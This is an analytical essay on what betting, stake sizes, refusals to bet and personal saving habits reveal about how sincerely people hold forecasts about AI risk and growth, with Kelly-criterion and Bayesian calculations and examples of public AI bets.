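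Paying people for correct answers can get them to state a fact they know but would rather not mention, but nobody knows the answer to a question about 2100. Graham paid people for correct predictions about the economy, which they also could not look up. He found no evidence that partisans had been exaggerating, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

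Graham and Yair (2023) similarly concluded that most people who said fraud had decided the 2020 American election seemed to believe it, including those who expected the fraud to lead to Donald Trump's reinstatement. That prediction was wrong, even though the people who made it seemed sincere. About half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim were confident in it, and the rest only suspected it was probably true. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone might likewise be firmly convinced or just giving a best guess, and accepting an even-money bet would not show which.

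These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI, but they suggest that most of the disagreement is sincere. Even if paying people removed a third of the 20-point gap between the median worrier and the median sceptic of 2023, as it did with the partisan gap, about 13 points would remain. Small payments would also be a weak incentive over such a long period, because at 4% interest, $2 due in 2100 is worth about 11 cents in 2026.

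### How much a believer should stake

If most people already mean what they say, the size of a stake might still show how strongly they believe it. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the share of their wealth that a bettor should risk. Suppose the bettor believes an event has probability p and can bet on it at odds of n:1. If they stake a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + nf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Kelly's bettor chooses f to make the expected logarithm of wealth as large as possible:

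p × ln(1 + nf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = p − (1 − p)/n.

Someone who thinks an outcome has a 30% chance and can bet on it at 4:1 odds should stake 0.30 − 0.70/4 = 0.125, or 12.5% of their wealth. With $100,000, they would risk $12,500 and end up with either $150,000 or $87,500.

| Belief | Share of wealth to stake at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | nothing |
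| 22% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 6.25% |
| 30% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 87.5% |

Three people bet on explosive growth at these odds in August 2026. MacAskill's $10,000 would be the right stake for someone who had $80,000 and thought the chance of winning was 30%. The $25,000 that Albanie and Cohen each staked would be right for someone who had $200,000 and thought the same. If someone with $1 million staked $25,000, the same rule would imply that they put the chance at only 22%. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the bettors' beliefs from their stakes, because they don't know how much money the bettors have.

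The rule recommends very large stakes for someone betting against a boom, because a bet on a likely event is safer. Ho risked $200,000 to win $50,000. Under the rule, that is the right stake for someone who is 95% sure there will be no boom and has about $267,000, or someone who is 85% sure and has $800,000.

Few people follow the Kelly rule, and there are good reasons to stake less than it recommends. A thoughtful opponent's willingness to bet is evidence that the bettor may be wrong. If it lowers the bettor's belief from 30% to 25%, the recommended stake falls by half, from 12.5% of their money to 6.25%. Still staking 12.5% would mean taking twice the recommended risk for almost no long-run growth. The rule also assumes that money keeps its value whatever happens, so it isn't useful for sizing a bet that the winner won't live to collect.

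Many bets on AI are far smaller than the rule would suggest for anyone with savings. For a person with $100,000, the rule recommends staking $100 at 4:1 if they think the outcome is about 20.1% likely, but someone who thought it was 60% likely might also stake only $100. The stake shows at most which side of 20% their belief is on. At a belief of 30%, they expect to gain $50, which is hardly worth the time it takes to agree on the terms. People who make such bets mostly want to put a prediction on record. That can be worth doing, because the damage to a forecaster's reputation from a public mistake may matter more than losing $100, but such a small bet is weak evidence of how confident they are.

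### Betting for an audience

A large stake can also mislead if the bettor is paying for attention. Colbourn wrote under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he wanted to show how serious he was, and that he would count the bet as a success if it persuaded even one more person to take AI doom as seriously as he did. He thought a small sum would have less impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet of this kind.

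One reader thought it slightly harmful to make a bet that loses money on average, present it as a judgement about the facts, and hope the publicity makes up for the loss. The reader cited a more extreme example, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he conceded in 2023. Another worried that when people bet to send a signal, it becomes harder to tell from any bet what people actually think. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

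The critics are right that the bet doesn't show how likely Colbourn thinks extinction is. Suppose a campaigner put the chance of extinction before 2028 at only 10% and accepted his terms. They would expect to repay €18,000 before inflation, about €6,000 more than €10,000 would be worth by then at a 5% discount rate. A campaigner might willingly pay that much for publicity, so we can't tell from the bet whether someone believes 10% or 48%. The bet is still good evidence that Colbourn is worried about AI, because someone who wasn't would have no reason to pay for this kind of publicity. He was also unusually open about his motive, which makes the bet less misleading than it could have been.

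People can use generous odds in the same way. When Marcus and Brundage agreed on their ten tasks, Brundage risked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. They later explained that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part. That explanation is fair to Marcus. He would expect to profit from these terms if he thought he had more than a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance is compatible with almost any sceptical view.

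Brundage's acceptance is harder to interpret. If he put his chance of winning at 80%, he would expect to lose 0.20 × $20,000 − 0.80 × $2,000 = $2,400. He might still accept to show confidence in views he had already published. The real cost is also lower, because each man will donate his own stake whoever wins, and the result only decides which charity receives it. If Brundage thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him $1,000. The ratio of loss to gain is still 10:1, but if he values both charities equally, he has no financial reason to care who wins.

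### The professor's pension

Some critics look at how forecasters live instead of whether they bet. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a festival panel at which a computer science professor said there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected he didn't want to admit that his forecast had no effect on his life.

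The professor could answer that he is planning for the futures in which humanity survives, because only then will he need a pension. The strength of this answer depends on how likely he thinks survival is. Suppose someone with a probability s of living to retirement divides their wealth between spending now and spending in retirement, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount to their well-being. Ignoring interest, they should save a share s/(1 + s) of their wealth.

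| Chance of doom before retirement | Share of wealth to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

Someone who sincerely puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% would still save for a pension much as anyone else would. An ordinary pension makes little sense for someone who puts it at 99%, so Bloom was right to press this particular professor. Asking the median person worried about AI in 2023 the same question would reveal almost nothing.

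Pessimists also have trouble knowing what to do instead. Someone who fears a nuclear war started by machines might buy land in New Zealand and store food, but that would be useless against a superintelligence that kills everyone. If people lose control gradually while the economy booms, it would be better to save and invest now. Someone who is unsure which of these will happen has no obvious alternative to ordinary saving. Even a pessimist who is right about the catastrophe could be ruined by betting on falling markets if a boom comes first.

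Unusual behaviour can also damage people's credibility, especially if they want to persuade officials. If a pessimist tells a minister that they have a normal pension, they may seem insincere. If they say they cashed it in to pay for a bunker and travel, the minister may dismiss them as eccentric. Because either answer can count against the pessimist, asking about their pension can't measure what they believe.

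Even people who clearly believe they will die soon don't always live very differently. After a fatal diagnosis, people typically change their non-medical spending less than one might expect. Sincere belief can change long-term plans, as it does for young carriers of the Huntington's gene, but it often doesn't change daily habits.

Suppose 60% of people who sincerely believed in a 99% chance of doom would still keep a normal pension, as would 90% of people who were exaggerating. By Bayes' rule, learning that the professor has one multiplies the odds that he is sincere by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which is about 0.6 bits of evidence against his sincerity. Giving up a career or a large part of one's income to work on AI safety would be stronger evidence, in this case for sincerity. Many prominent pessimists have done something like this, though doing it may be what made them prominent.

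Optimists and sceptics may also behave in ways that don't match their predictions. An optimist who is sure that AI will make everyone rich by 2035 may still save for old age, despite having little reason to, and a sceptic who calls AI a bubble may have a pension fund invested heavily in technology shares. Their ordinary habits are no better evidence of insincerity than the pessimist's, because employers, families and tax rules push all of them towards the same behaviour.

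### Reading a refusal

Declining a bet is more specific than keeping a pension, but what it shows depends on the terms. Colbourn had hoped to bet against an effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. He thought that would send a stronger signal than betting against people who already took AI risk seriously. But most of the interest under Grilo's post came from effective altruists.

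Accelerationists may refuse a bet on AI doom because they doubt they would be repaid or expect better returns elsewhere, so a refusal doesn't show that they secretly fear doom. Colbourn preferred terms that repaid double the money after five years. Someone who is certain of survival and could earn 5% a year elsewhere should still refuse if they expect to receive less than 64% of the repayment, and a stranger might reasonably expect less. An accelerationist might also refuse because they are confident enough in AI to expect 25% a year from investing in AI companies, which would triple the money in five years.

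People with moderate views may never bet. One reader of Grilo's post expected that there would usually be people with more extreme views on both sides who would rather bet with each other. If three people put the chance of an event at 1%, 20% and 90%, the first and the last can offer each other much better terms than either can offer the person in the middle. We therefore can't tell from that person's lack of bets whether they really believe their 20% estimate.

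A refusal to bet is informative when both sides can check the outcome, the odds are attractive given the person's stated belief, and the money would matter to that person whether they win or lose. The table applies these conditions to some well-known offers about AI.

| Offer | Can they check it? | Do the odds suit the stated belief? | Does the money matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBoer to Alexander, on a normal economy in 2029 | Mostly | No, Alexander expected much the same by then | Yes |
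| Marcus to Musk, on AGI by 2029 | Mostly | Yes, at even odds | Hardly |
| Greenblatt to Grilo, on automated engineers by 2031 | Yes | No, Grilo also thought this likely | Yes, it was too much of his savings |
| Colbourn to accelerationists, on survival | Yes | Yes, if he repays | Yes |

Musk's silence comes closest to revealing what he believes, since the first offer matched his own forecast. But even the later offer of $10 million was less than 0.01% of his fortune, which exceeds $100 billion, so he had little to gain except publicity, and he already gets plenty of that. The accelerationists' refusals also reveal little, because the odds suit them only if they trust Colbourn to pay.

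A pundit who claims to be 90% sure that AI will pass a particular exam by the end of next year would have fewer excuses for refusing a bet. Suppose a critic offers an even bet of $1,000, a third party holds both stakes, and an examiner acceptable to both sides will grade the answers. At the claimed 90%, the pundit's expected gain is $800. If 80% of sincere people would accept this offer but only 20% of exaggerators would, a refusal multiplies the odds that the pundit is sincere by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, which is two bits of evidence against sincerity.

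Suppose the pundit predicts doom, and the critic offers a prepaid bet at a worse rate than a bank loan. Perhaps 10% of sincere pessimists and 5% of exaggerators would accept for the publicity. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the pundit is sincere by 0.90/0.95, which is less than a tenth of a bit of evidence against sincerity.
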